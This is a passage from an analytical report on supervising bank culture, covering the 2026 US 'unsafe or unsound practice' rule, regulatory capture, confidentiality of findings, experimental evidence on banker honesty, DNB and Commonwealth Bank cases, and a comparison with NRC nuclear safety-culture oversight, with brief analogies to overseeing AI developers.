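An American appeals court raised a similar concern in a 1981 case involving Gulf Federal, a savings association. The supervisor argued that it could intervene because the association's treatment of customers might reduce public confidence in it. The court rejected this argument, warning of "open-ended supervision". A supervisor who tried to penalise a bank for "complacency" alone would probably get the same response.

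However, supervisors can't avoid judgment by ignoring culture. Even the OCC and FDIC, which set out in 2026 to restrain their examiners, declined to make them quantify the probability of harm. The agencies explained in the Federal Register (2026) that numbers based on subjective assumptions would give a "false sense of precision". They also left examiners to judge what counts as prudent banking. They do require "objective facts and sound reasoning", which examiners must share with the bank.

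Some findings about culture can meet that standard. Commonwealth Bank's staff marked money-laundering issues as closed too early, and an examiner can object to that without a theory of the bank's shared assumptions. DNB's distinction between behaviour and interpretation therefore has a legal use. Supervisors who take strong measures nearly always turn the finding about culture into something concrete. UK regulators penalised one thing that Staley did, and APRA tied the release of Commonwealth Bank's capital to its remedial plan.

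This approach has a drawback, because a supervisor has nothing to convert when a bad culture has not yet led to a record of missed deadlines. The objection is therefore strongest against drastic measures taken early, which is unfortunate because supervisors look at culture in order to act early. It has little force against private feedback, which a board is free to reject.

### The American standards of August 2026

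The OCC and FDIC issued their rule on 27 August 2026, and it took effect on 2 November. The Federal Reserve did not join them, but according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), it has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

Under the rule, an agency taking enforcement action over an "unsafe or unsound practice" must show that the bank departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also show that the practice has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or is likely to harm it or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk if it continues. For a "matter requiring attention", the formal finding that a bank must correct, examiners need only show that they could reasonably expect such harm under current or foreseeable conditions. Agencies can also base a formal finding on a violation of banking law,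 but they intend to do so only for substantive violations, such as repeated ones or self-dealing by insiders.

The agencies define financial harm as damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk, which are all the CAMELS components except management.

A concern that does not meet these tests becomes a "supervisory observation". The bank need not act on it, write a plan or show it to the board. Examiners are not allowed to track whether the bank has responded, or to make the observation a formal finding just because the bank has ignored it through several examinations. They can still use the underlying facts when they rate the bank. For most concerns about culture, American examiners can therefore influence a bank only through private feedback and any effect the rating has.

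Commonwealth Bank's history suggests how this would work. In 2015 an examiner applying the American standards could have pointed to many overdue audit issues, but would have struggled to show that they threatened the finances of such a profitable bank. The money-laundering failures would have been easier to act on, because the agencies count money-laundering law as banking law. But the examiner needs an actual violation, and can offer just an observation if they only expect one.

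The agencies defend the rule on the grounds that examiners had been spending banks' time on the wrong things. They agreed with commenters who complained that a high share of findings concerned non-financial risk, and that examiners were making policy privately, one bank at a time, instead of through public rulemaking. They also criticised examiners for waiting to see whether a bank's fix would last before closing a finding, as APRA did for a year with Commonwealth Bank. The OCC expects the 986 institutions it supervises to save more than $100 million a year. In October the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, said the rule would focus oversight and not water it down, according to Law360's *FDIC's Hill Says Supervision Rule Won't Tie Examiner Hands*. The American Action Forum, a think tank, expects less overreach and more consistency, but only if the agencies manage "cultural change within supervisory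 ranks".

Opponents think the agencies will now act too late. In a February letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren and four other senators urged them to withdraw the proposal. American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal* summarises their argument that examiners would have to ignore low-probability catastrophic risks and wait until harm was evident. Some commenters made much the same argument, but the agencies kept the word "likely". They answered that formal findings need a lower probability than enforcement action does. In their view, an examiner could have issued a formal finding to Silicon Valley Bank during 2022, because a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable.

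That is a fair answer for Silicon Valley Bank, where the examiner could have shown how interest rates would lead to losses. It is less convincing for a weakness like poor risk culture, which could lead to many different failures, each unlikely on its own. The OCC concedes that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks and "in extreme cases" contribute to a bank's failure, though it considers this unlikely.

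In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on the regulators to scrap the new policies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* describes the concern that the policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled threats. Examiners can still raise cyber risks under the rule, and the agencies mention outdated operating systems and poor patching as weaknesses that might qualify. But before anyone had exploited a weakness, an examiner would have to argue that it could be expected to cause material financial harm, which may be difficult when attackers' abilities are changing every few months.

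The retreat began before 2026. *Study shows decade-long decline in federal enforcement activity* (Campbell, 2026) reports that public citations by federal banking regulators had fallen steadily for ten years, under both parties.

Supervisors outside the United States have kept more ways to act on a finding about culture. In Australia, APRA raised ANZ's capital add-on in 2025 while calling the bank financially sound. An American examiner would now find it hard to justify even a formal finding about risk culture at a bank they thought financially sound, unless the bank had also broken the law. In Europe the ECB has softened its plans for guidance on culture, but its supervisors still score each large bank's governance and risk management every year, and the overall assessment influences how much capital the bank must hold.

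### Why supervisors may not use the powers they have

The American debate is mostly about how much examiners should be allowed to do, but at Silicon Valley Bank they already had the powers they needed. They had issued dozens of findings, and the Federal Reserve had downgraded the parent company's governance rating seven months before the bank failed. Yet supervisors still hadn't escalated to stronger measures by the time depositors ran.

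Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic all failed in the spring of 2023, and members of Congress, bank lobbyists and the agencies themselves all blamed supervision. Tarullo starts from this unusual agreement. Yet Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. Capital and liquidity rules now imply an answer, and if a bank mostly complied with them, it isn't obvious what its supervisors failed to do.

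Tarullo proposes that supervisors protect the balance the rules already strike between lending and the risk of failure. They would look for activities that defeat the limits on risk, whether or not the bank intends this or breaks a rule. This would give culture supervision a narrower and more defensible purpose. A supervisor would care about a silent board because silence can let risk grow beyond what the rules assume, and would not need a view on what makes a bank virtuous.

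Tarullo doubts that supervisors can reliably do even this. The problems at the three banks built up over several years, under agency leaders appointed by presidents of both parties. Supervision exists because outsiders can't easily see a bank's risks. For the same reason, agency leaders can't easily tell whether an examiner is doing a good job, and Congress can't easily judge the leaders. Leaders respond by standardising examiners' work, which discourages the judgment that makes supervision worth having and produces the pointless demands that banks complain about.

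If this is right, the 2026 standards may reduce the number of pointless demands, but they won't make a good examiner more willing to press a bank on something serious. Tarullo thinks small reforms would help only slightly, and that AI tools for supervisors may eventually be the best remedy.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator drifts towards serving the interests, or sharing the outlook, of the firms it oversees. In material capture, the regulator wants something in return. An examiner may go easy on a bank in the hope of working there, or an agency head may do so to please politicians close to the industry. Cultural capture can happen without anyone having to gain from it. An examiner who spends years among clever, courteous, well-paid people can gradually come to see problems as they do and start to feel that a harsh finding would be unreasonable. This is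 harder to detect because the examiner sincerely holds that view.

Culture supervision is especially vulnerable to leniency because a supervisor who observes board meetings needs the directors' cooperation and may hesitate to risk it. Leniency is also hard to spot when findings depend on the supervisor's discretion. Anyone with the figures can notice a capital shortfall that an examiner overlooked, but it is hard to check an examiner's judgment that a board's silence was harmless.

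Supervisors can also have the faults they look for in banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors.

The most common remedy is rotation, which moves examiners to a different bank every few years. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDIC require rotation for certain case managers, the officials who oversee the supervision of particular banks. The FDIC had still not done so when GAO wrote to Hill about it on 8 June 2026. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) warns that this could compromise the case managers' independence and affect decisions about when to escalate a concern.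 The Federal Reserve and the OCC already rotate people in comparable posts, according to *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026). Dodd Frank Update's *GAO warns FDIC of regulatory capture shortcomings* (2020) describes an earlier GAO report that found weaknesses in how the FDIC guarded its examinations against capture.

When supervisors rotate, they take knowledge of the bank with them, and this loss is probably greater for culture work than for checking loan files. It takes time to learn which director the others defer to, and a new supervisor has to start again.

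Cooling-off periods address the risk that examiners will favour a bank because they hope to work there. American law requires senior examiners to wait a year before working for a bank they recently oversaw. This does not prevent examiners from sharing the bank's outlook, and a longer wait would make it harder to recruit specialists who have few other places to work.

Cross-firm reviews of the kind Hsu described help counter both forms of capture. A team that compares how twenty banks handle the same risk is not attached to any one of them, and its results can show that an on-site team has become too lenient.

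Outside review is useful when examiners' own superiors pressure them. GAO persuaded the FDIC to make managers consult the examination team before substantially changing its findings, which makes it harder to soften a report quietly. But GAO can't review every case. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership* concerns reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, may have pressured or removed examiners after bank executives complained. If these allegations are true, rotating examiners would not have helped, because the ones who lost their posts were those the banks had not captured.

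Hiring an outside reviewer raises the question of who chooses the reviewer. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2026), Bowman planned to have a consultancy, Starling Trust Sciences, review the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, and lawmakers asked what the review would cost and how the Federal Reserve had selected the firm.

### Why findings are confidential

Bank examination reports, ratings and letters between supervisors and banks are normally confidential, and American banks generally may not publish them without the supervisor's permission. One reason is that a manager is more likely to show an examiner an embarrassing internal audit if it won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Culture supervision depends even more on confidentiality, since few directors would describe a domineering chairman to someone who planned to publish the interview.

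Another reason for withholding findings applies only to banks. News that a supervisor has lost confidence in a bank's management could lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure the supervisor wanted to prevent. An AI developer has no depositors, and although it has trade secrets and security weaknesses to protect, these justify withholding particular details, not an entire finding about how its leaders behave.

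Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the supervisors. The public learned how many unresolved findings Silicon Valley Bank had only after it failed. Campbell reports a ten-year fall in public citations. Banks may have improved, supervisors may have become timid, or they may have done more of their work in private, and we can't tell which from the public figures alone. Confidentiality protects examiners who have been captured by the banks they supervise, as well as bankers who speak candidly. Even people who want less supervision object to the secrecy, as the complaint about private policymaking shows.

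In the United States, the FDIC in June and the OCC in August proposed allowing some disclosures of confidential information without the agency's prior approval (Morrison Foerster, *Monthly Deposits*, 2026). In July the bank regulators also said they would limit how they send and store the most sensitive examination material. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that they will make more use of alternatives, such as reading the material at the bank, and will tell banks within 72 hours if someone compromises their data.

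## Evidence on whether culture supervision works

Supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, so there is little public evidence on whether culture supervision works. The available evidence concerns three of the premises set out earlier: that culture contributes to serious failures, that outsiders can detect a bad culture, and that detection leads to change.

### Does banking culture make people dishonest?

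*Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) examined whether culture causes misconduct by comparing bankers with other bankers. This avoids the problems with two other kinds of evidence. The Commonwealth Bank inquiry can't show whether culture causes misconduct, because the panel started with a bank that had gone wrong and looked for reasons. Comparing bankers with other people can't show it either, because dishonest people might choose to go into banking.

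The researchers recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had worked in banking for 11.5 years on average, and split them randomly into two groups. One group answered seven questions about their work, such as which bank employed them, and the other answered seven about ordinary life, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Participants knew beforehand which side would win, and each win was worth about $20, so someone who lied about every loss could claim $200. To imitate the competition in banking, the researchers paid only people who reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen participant in a pilot study.

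Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but an honest group should report wins about half the time. The bankers who had answered questions about ordinary life reported 51.6% wins, close enough to half that chance could explain the difference. Those who had answered questions about their work reported 58.2%. A hundred tosses should produce about 50 losses, so people presumably reported about eight of those losses, or 16%, as wins. Cohn and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of the group had cheated.

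The bankers who had been thinking about work also agreed more strongly than the other bankers that social status depends on financial success, though they were no keener to be the best at what they did. The more strongly people linked status to financial success, the more wins they tended to report. Cohn and colleagues concluded that banking culture weakens the norm of honesty, possibly by making people more materialistic. Reminding 133 employees in other industries of their jobs had no significant effect on their honesty, and neither did asking 222 students about banks.

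Collins (2022), in *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, reads the same data differently. Employees from other industries who had not been reminded of their jobs reported 59.8% wins, slightly more than the bankers who had just been thinking about theirs. Collins regards the whole result as noise from a small sample. He therefore also rejects another possible conclusion, that bankers are unusually honest until something reminds them of work and then about as dishonest as everybody else.

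Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 1,282 people, including employees of one commercial bank in the Asia Pacific region and another in the Middle East. Two of their three groups of non-bankers worked for financial regulators.

| Group | People | Wins reported without a reminder of work | Wins reported after a reminder |
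|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bank employees, 2014 experiment | 128 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| Employees in other industries, 2014 experiment | 133 | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| Bank employees, Asia Pacific | 620 | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Employees in other industries, Asia Pacific | 242 | 54.8% | 58.5% |
| Bank employees, Middle East | 148 | 54.9% | 56.9% |
| Financial regulators, Middle East | 67 | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| Financial regulators, Europe | 205 | 52.6% | 52.2% |

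The reminder had no significant effect at either bank. At the Asia Pacific bank it raised reported wins by one percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to +4 points, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. That interval excludes the 6.6-point effect found in the original 2014 experiment. But the same calculation for the 2014 experiment gives an interval from just above zero to about 13 points, so the two intervals overlap. The original figure probably overstated the effect, if there is one.

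The replication differed from the original study. Its largest possible reward was about $140, and the researchers told participants that they were studying professional norms, whereas Cohn and colleagues had said their survey was about life satisfaction. The reminder also may not have worked at the Middle Eastern bank. Participants completed word fragments, and those thinking about banking should have turned "_ _ o c k" into "stock", but most wrote "clock". The equivalent check succeeded at the Asia Pacific bank. About 30% of the bankers there said they knew of similar research, but the reminder had no significant effect on the others either.

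*Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (Ritter, 2019) reports the reply from Cohn and colleagues, who said they had never meant to imply that every bank has a problematic culture. The bank they studied was in several high-profile legal disputes over its business practices, and its work included trading and investment banking. They thought that banks with a history of misconduct would be less likely to give the second team access, so that team's sample would be different from theirs.

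The second team largely shares this worry. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), the researchers approached 27 financial institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only the two commercial banks agreed to take part. Collins accepts the objection in part but complains that publicity then protects a finding from replication.

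The refusals matter for supervision however one interprets the coin-toss results. Researchers who need a bank's permission will mostly study banks that are confident about their culture, while a supervisor with legal powers can also examine banks that would refuse.

Another experiment suggests the opposite of the 2014 one. Huber and Huber (2020), in *Bad bankers no more?*, asked 415 financial professionals and 270 students to report one of two numbers, when telling the truth would cost them money. According to Collins, the professionals were more honest when the task had a financial setting.

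These experiments don't establish that banking culture generally makes people dishonest. They don't rule it out either, because, as Collins points out, answering a few questions about banking is very different from spending months among colleagues in a bank. Supervisors also need to know about more than dishonesty, which is all the coin-tossing task measures. Few of the failures at Commonwealth Bank depended on a lie, and most involved managers who assumed that someone else was dealing with the problem. For failures of this kind, the first premise still rests mainly on case studies and on surveys that find a correlation.

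### Can outsiders measure culture?

At Macquarie University in Australia, the financial risk researcher Elizabeth Sheedy and the psychologist Barbara Griffin developed a staff questionnaire on risk culture. *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* (2014) used it to examine 113 business units in three major banks. Their later paper, *Risk governance, structures, culture, and behavior* (2018), found that risk culture varied between business units as well as between firms and countries. Staff mostly thought their banks' formal arrangements for managing risk were effective, except for pay. Staff managed risk better where those arrangements were effective and the culture was favourable.

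That partly supports the first premise, but the evidence comes from a staff survey, and people who like their employer may rate its culture, its rules and their colleagues' behaviour all highly. The variation between units is more useful to a supervisor, because it suggests that the questionnaire measures something specific to each unit and that a single verdict on a bank's culture could hide growing problems in one department.

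Sheedy and Griffin also found that senior leaders tended to view risk culture more favourably than staff did. At Commonwealth Bank, the most senior managers were the most confident that the bank would protect someone who reported misconduct. DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), which reviews examinations of 19 banks since 2015, found that about half of them had an optimistic view of their own risk culture. Those banks were especially likely to leave their risk and compliance staff little room to challenge decisions. Leaders' good opinion of their bank's culture is therefore poor evidence that the culture is good, and may even be a warning sign.

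DNB relies on judgment rather than a numerical score. Its examiners survey and interview board members, watch a board meeting, survey employees, and then defend their conclusions to colleagues who took no part in the examination. *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports that DNB staff tried a numerical measure in an early pilot and dropped it. The paper draws on interviews about the programme with 25 people, including DNB staff, executives of supervised firms, and the lawyers and consultants who advise those firms.

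These people disagreed about whether directors behave naturally with an examiner in the room. One banker said the directors had resolved to be on their best behaviour but forgot about the examiners after five minutes. Another recalled that the examiners thought "a real macho CEO" could keep up an act for only half an hour. But one chief executive had stopped an observed meeting to tell colleagues that they were "acting weird". That board settled its disagreements before observed meetings because it feared DNB would misread them. A consultant said clients postponed sensitive topics until the examiners had gone.

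Both accounts could be right. People would find it hard to hide how they treat colleagues throughout a three-hour meeting, but they can easily take an item off the agenda. Watching a meeting is therefore probably a decent way to learn whether they interrupt or defer to one another, but a poor way to learn what they avoid discussing. To learn that, an examiner needs records and interviews with more junior staff. Similarly, DNB draws no major conclusions from a single meeting and uses observation to test an impression it has already formed.

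Several interviewees thought that DNB paid too much attention to the chief executive and the board, and Sheedy and Griffin's finding that culture varies between business units supports them. Others wanted measurable indicators so that examinations could be compared. One banker said that his bank already predicted problems from regular surveys. DNB's staff feared that a scorecard would turn into box-ticking, which is a reasonable fear given how often supervisors have resorted to checklists. But without a common measure, it is hard to show that two teams of examiners would reach the same verdict on the same board.

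It is also unclear how well a supervisor's verdict on a firm predicts what later happens to it. Raaijmakers, in a contribution to Starling Insights, asserts that studying behaviour "has a predictive quality with regard to future performance" but gives no figures. The second premise depends on this claim. DNB is one of the few organisations that could check it, because it has findings going back to 2010 and knows what later became of the firms.

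### Does supervision change how banks behave?

By 2015 DNB had carried out 54 examinations: 20 of banks, 17 of insurers, 11 of pension funds and 6 of trust offices. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors and sets the corporate governance code, reports in *De Nederlandsche Bank* that the examiners found fundamental risks in behaviour and culture in 34 cases. The examiners were also dissatisfied with some of the remedies, which did not always go far enough and which firms applied inconsistently.

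Examiners found something they considered serious at 34 of the 54 firms (63%), but this does not show whether they were right. If, hypothetically, four of the 54 firms were heading for a major failure and the examiners identified all four, the other 30 warnings would still have concerned firms that were not in that kind of danger. If none of the 34 firms later failed, an outsider could not tell whether DNB had prevented four failures or there had been none to prevent.

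DNB's 2023 review reports improvements since 2015. Boards discussed behaviour and culture more systematically, and most of the 19 banks had tried to improve how they made decisions, for example by recording the opinions of their risk and compliance staff. At banks that DNB had examined more than once, leaders thought harder about their habits and tried to change them.

But at half the banks, top managers still did not reflect regularly and tended to choose quick fixes. At about half, employees saw little behaviour at the top that they wanted to copy. DNB describes a bank that had made risk management a priority, but whose leaders gave attention only to commercial successes and never to deals that someone had blocked as too risky, so employees concluded that commercial success mattered more than managing risk.

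DNB is judging the results of its own work, and the way it selects banks makes those results harder to interpret. It examined most of the 19 because something about them had caused concern, so they should look worse than the average bank, which makes the general improvement a little more impressive. For banks that DNB visited repeatedly, however, selection makes improvement less impressive, because firms that attract attention at a bad moment often recover somewhat on their own. DNB also acknowledges that society now expects more of banks and that other supervisors have become interested in culture, and either could have produced some of the change.

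An earlier study by DNB and the Dutch markets authority looked at how well five large banks and insurers could change. According to VoxEU, the study found that the firms were genuinely willing to change but did not always set clear priorities and struggled to make changes last.

Conley and colleagues provide the most independent evidence, although they did not set out to measure effectiveness and draw no conclusion about it. They say the programme's "tangible effect" remains unproven. DNB's staff told them that DNB had persuaded a chief executive who was clearly wrong for the job to leave, and that he or she later thanked DNB. A board member at another institution was furious about DNB's report, but two years later the institution had made the changes. A third institution resisted, and a follow-up there found little change and lasting resentment.

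Some of the bankers thought the examinations had no effect, sometimes because DNB had told them that their culture was fine. Others found it useful to have an outsider show them how they behaved, including one who disliked what DNB had said about his leadership style. A recurring complaint was that the examiners were too junior, and retired executives on bank boards apparently disliked having a 32-year-old assess them. One outside adviser had seen DNB's work change the culture of several banks. Another saw no evidence yet that the programme was working, and suspected that two banks had changed mainly because they worried about public opinion.

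One lawyer who had advised many boards said the programme had made supervisory boards, the non-executive directors who oversee management in Dutch companies, ask tougher questions. But the lawyer thought much less would have changed without the threat of a sanction. DNB separately assesses whether directors are fit and proper to hold their posts, and many bankers believed that a bad culture examination would count against them in that assessment. DNB's staff denied any direct connection. If the lawyer is right, some of the programme's effect came from bankers' fear of losing their posts. If an overseer of AI developers had no power over anyone's job, it could not count on the same fear.

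The sample limits what anyone can conclude from these interviews. Conley and colleagues interviewed everyone who accepted an invitation, but several bankers declined, including people at one large bank whose executive board had discussed the request. Those who declined may have had a bad experience, though the researchers point out that an examination that forced a bank to change could have been unpleasant but effective. Raaijmakers says that the institutions that push back hardest are always the ones with the worst problems. If so, interviewing volunteers will make banks look healthier than they are, and perhaps make the supervisor look better too. *To catch a frisbee* (Smeehuijzen, Conley and colleagues, 2018) also draws on 25 interviews about the programme, so it probably doesn't count as separate evidence.

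DNB's publications also cite an evaluation in which an independent Dutch consultancy called the method "original and effective". Conley and colleagues suspect that bankers' fairly warm reception of the programme depends on Dutch business culture, and doubt that it would work as well in a larger banking system.

Commonwealth Bank's reforms are better documented, but they don't show how much difference supervision made either. In 2018 the bank acted on much the same criticism that its managers had disputed in 2015, so a better diagnosis can't explain much of the change in its response. Within about two years the bank had also faced publicity, a higher capital requirement, a court case and a change of leaders, and nobody can separate their effects.

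### What the ING case can show

In 2018 ING, one of the largest banks under DNB's supervision, settled a money laundering case. By then DNB had been examining behaviour and culture for about eight years, so critics can fairly ask how much good the examinations did.

The case shows that a country can have the world's most developed programme of culture supervision and still have a serious compliance failure at a major bank. The programme could still be useful, because it may prevent some failures while missing others. A settlement can also concern conduct that began years earlier, so its date is a poor guide to when supervision should have worked.

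Without DNB's findings, the public can't tell what its culture examiners saw. They may never have looked at the people responsible for money-laundering controls, who in any bank mostly work well below the board. In that case, the lesson would be about where to look. They may have looked and found nothing wrong, which would count against the second premise. Or they may have seen the problem and failed to get the bank to act, as APRA did at Commonwealth Bank in 2015, which would count against the third.

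### Why the effect is hard to estimate

Besides confidentiality, the way supervisors choose firms makes the programme hard to evaluate. They choose firms that worry them, so a simple comparison would probably show more scandals at examined banks than at unexamined ones, even if the examinations helped. There is also no obvious comparison group. Every large bank has a supervisor, and DNB publishes its general findings so that firms it has not examined can learn from them. If those firms improve as a result, the difference between the two groups shrinks even though the programme is working.

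Serious failures are also rare. Nineteen banks over eight years amount to about 150 bank-years. If, again for illustration, 2% of banks suffered a serious failure each year and culture supervision halved that rate, 150 bank-years would include about three failures without culture supervision and one or two with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. An 80% chance of detecting even this large effect would require about 2,300 bank-years in each group, by a standard calculation. That means following nearly 300 examined banks and as many unexamined ones for eight years, which no single country's supervisor could do with its large banks.

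Researchers therefore have to measure something that happens more often than failure. Possible measures from Commonwealth Bank's records include how long serious audit issues stay open, how often managers extend deadlines, and how many issues auditors reopen because staff closed them too early. Researchers can count these without judging anyone's character. But they would still have to show that such measures predict serious failures, and a bank that knew about the measures could improve its numbers without improving anything else.

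### Studies that would do better

Raaijmakers says that DNB's in-depth reviews were difficult to scale, so a supervisor with few examiners has to make most firms wait. It could test whether the reviews work by examining the most worrying firms immediately and the rest in random order. Among the rest, the firms still waiting would be a fair comparison for those already examined. Researchers would measure overdue audit issues and run an anonymous staff survey at all the firms before the first examination, and repeat both every year. People outside the examination team should run the survey, because staff who have just met the examiners may give the answers they think the examiners want.

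If examining firms in random order is politically impossible, a supervisor that scores firms for risk could examine every firm above a fixed score. Firms just above and just below that score should be much alike, so later differences between them would be some evidence of the examination's effect. Researchers could also use differences in supervisory attention that are unrelated to risk. For example, the biggest bank in a district of small ones may get more attention than a similar bank in a district of much larger ones. Comparing such banks would test the effect of supervision in general, but it would not show whether supervising culture adds to that effect.

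The second premise needs a different, cheaper test. Two teams could examine the same board separately and compare their conclusions before discussing them. Examiners could also record, at the end of each examination, which problems they expected and how likely they thought each one was. Five years later, outside researchers bound by the same secrecy rules could compare the predictions with events and publish only the totals. The supervisor would then learn whether its psychologists predict problems better than its accountants do, without compromising directors' confidentiality.

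A supervisor would learn little from even a well-run trial that randomised between companies, because there are too few frontier AI developers. It could instead randomise the order in which it examined teams within each company. This would be informative if risk culture varies between teams as it does between business units in banks, although colleagues in one company would hear about each other's examinations much faster than rival banks do.

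## Banks and nuclear plants compared on method and speed

Nuclear regulators also assess culture, and a frontier AI developer may be more like a nuclear plant than a bank, because its mistakes could cause physical harm. One reason to prefer the bank method anyway is that it is supposed to be faster, which matters for the fourth premise set out earlier, that change comes fast enough. Whether the bank method is faster depends on which part of the process is timed.

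### How nuclear regulators assess safety culture

The term "safety culture" spread after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used it to explain what had gone wrong. In 1991 they defined it, roughly, as whatever makes an organisation give safety issues the attention their significance deserves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, works from a similar idea and has published nine traits of a healthy safety culture. The traits listed in NRC's *Outreach and Education Materials* include a questioning attitude, leaders' values and actions on safety, and the ability to identify and resolve problems. According to the NRC, the list isn't binding because its policy statement is not a regulation, and the agency does not monitor the traits themselves.

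The NRC looks for signs of a poor culture in its inspection findings. If an inspector discovers that a maintenance crew skipped a step, the inspector grades the problem by its significance for safety, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. The inspector then tags it with the habit that did most to cause it, such as managers spending too little time in the plant. If enough findings carry the same tag, the NRC warns the operator that its culture may be at fault.

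Serious findings also move a plant along a scale of columns, and the NRC examines culture more closely in the higher columns. According to *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023), inspectors rely mainly on the tags at plants in the first two columns. In the third, they check whether the operator has considered culture as a cause, and can run their own evaluation if the operator has overlooked a likely weakness. In the fourth, they review the operator's culture assessment and carry out a full one themselves.

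NRC guidance from April 2025 sets out how to do the full assessment. Assessors interview staff, run focus groups with randomly chosen people, watch work and management meetings, and follow up on past events. They study each trait with at least two methods, and at least two assessors collect the information independently. They also count how often supervisors mention deadlines in meetings compared with safety, for example. They are supposed to ignore low morale, or staff's dislike of a particular manager, unless it points to a wider weakness in the safety culture.

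DNB works in much the same way. Its examiners also watch meetings, and they accept a conclusion only when several methods support it. The two approaches differ more in where officials look and what prompts them to begin an examination.

| | Banks (DNB) | Nuclear plants (NRC) |
|---|---|---|
| **What officials examine** | Mostly the boardroom: how leaders decide, communicate and treat each other | The whole plant, including operations, maintenance, engineering and security |
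| **What they judge it against** | No fixed ideal; a few touchstones, and the risk that the behaviour creates | Nine published traits |
| **Who looks** | Organisational psychologists and other supervisors | Resident and visiting inspectors; trained culture assessors at plants in trouble |
| **What triggers a close look** | A supervisor's concern, or a theme DNB is studying at several firms | Findings serious enough to move the plant down the scale |
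| **How they use the result** | Confidential discussion with the board, then follow-up | Inspection reports, and corrections the operator must make |

DNB deliberately sets no fixed ideal for a firm's culture. *Toezichtmethodieken gedrag en cultuur*, a DNB brochure on its early examinations, explains that every firm develops its own habits and that DNB looks for the ones that create risk. Its criteria include whether leaders make room for other opinions and set realistic targets. Some of the people Smeehuijzen and colleagues interviewed suspected that DNB had definite views about the right culture but left them unstated to avoid having to defend them.

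A published list addresses that complaint, and an AI developer would know from it in advance what assessors were looking for. Inspectors still have to use judgment, and two of them can disagree about whether a crew has a questioning attitude. In *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (2025), Ho Nieh, who became the NRC's chairman soon afterwards, objected to the "inherent subjectivity" of the tags and to the effort inspectors spent applying them to minor problems.

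### Early warning at nuclear plants

An NRC team reviewed how the culture programme had worked from 2007 to 2021, and McKenna reports that the programme worked best at the plants in the most trouble. Only five plants had been through the full assessment since 2006, and none of them had later slipped back into the third or fourth column. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. Those plants also received the NRC's most intensive inspection of everything else, so the culture assessment may have contributed little to the result.

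The programme was weaker at getting operators to act early. A 2014 review found no correlation between formal culture warnings and a plant's position on the scale. The warnings may have been mostly noise, or they may have worked so well that many operators fixed their problems in time. McKenna accepts that nobody can tell how many did. But some operators received warnings over several assessment cycles and apparently took no meaningful action.

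One plant had open warnings from 2007 until 2011, when it dropped into the third column. Another had concerns about its culture recorded by inspectors as early as 2016 but did not reach the third column until 2020. In both cases, inspectors had correctly identified a concern about four years before a closer review.

Reaching the third column did not guarantee a thorough evaluation either. Two other plants had formal warnings in 2008 and entered the column that year. Inspectors decided that the operators had correctly identified the cultural causes and chose not to run their own evaluation. Both plants were back in the third column in 2010 and needed even more intensive oversight by 2011.

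The early warnings then mostly stopped. Until 2015, a plant could receive a warning for four findings with the same tag within a year if the NRC's regional office also doubted that the operator would deal with them. The new threshold was six findings with the same tag in three consecutive cycles, or a total of 20 findings about human performance or 12 about identifying and resolving problems. The NRC had derived these numbers from its findings in 2009–2013. But between 2015 and 2020 the number of green findings fell by almost 75%, largely because the agency had changed how it screened them. A plant that would once have collected 20 findings about human performance might now collect five, even if its staff behaved the same way. By the 2023 review, no plant had received a warning in either category under the new threshold.

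McKenna's team wanted inspectors to be able to evaluate culture independently at plants in the second column. It also listed the option of a routine culture assessment every two or three years, which the NRC's commissioners had rejected in 2004. Some staff and managers disagreed with the team because they thought the agency had been right to decide in 2015 that it would wait for worse performance before any major intervention, including one about culture.

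The commissioners have since moved further from early intervention. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records their decision in January to have inspectors tag findings by broad area, such as human performance, and no longer by the particular habit. Several white findings will also no longer put a plant in the third column. Nieh argued that the oversight process "was not designed to be a predictive program", and that inspectors stationed at the plants would notice a decline. Nieh also pointed out that the NRC has few behavioural scientists and that industry bodies watch safety culture more closely than it does.

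Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* shows that 90 of the 95 American reactors are now in the best performance category and the other five are in the second. None is low enough on the scale that the NRC would normally consider assessing culture itself. This may be because the plants are well run, but the ratings would look much the same if it had become harder for a reactor to move down the scale.

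The bank method has the advantage of starting earlier. A bank supervisor can examine a board because something about it seems wrong, while the NRC generally waits for equipment or procedures to fail. At an AI developer, the first failure serious enough to justify an examination might be one that an overseer badly wanted to prevent.

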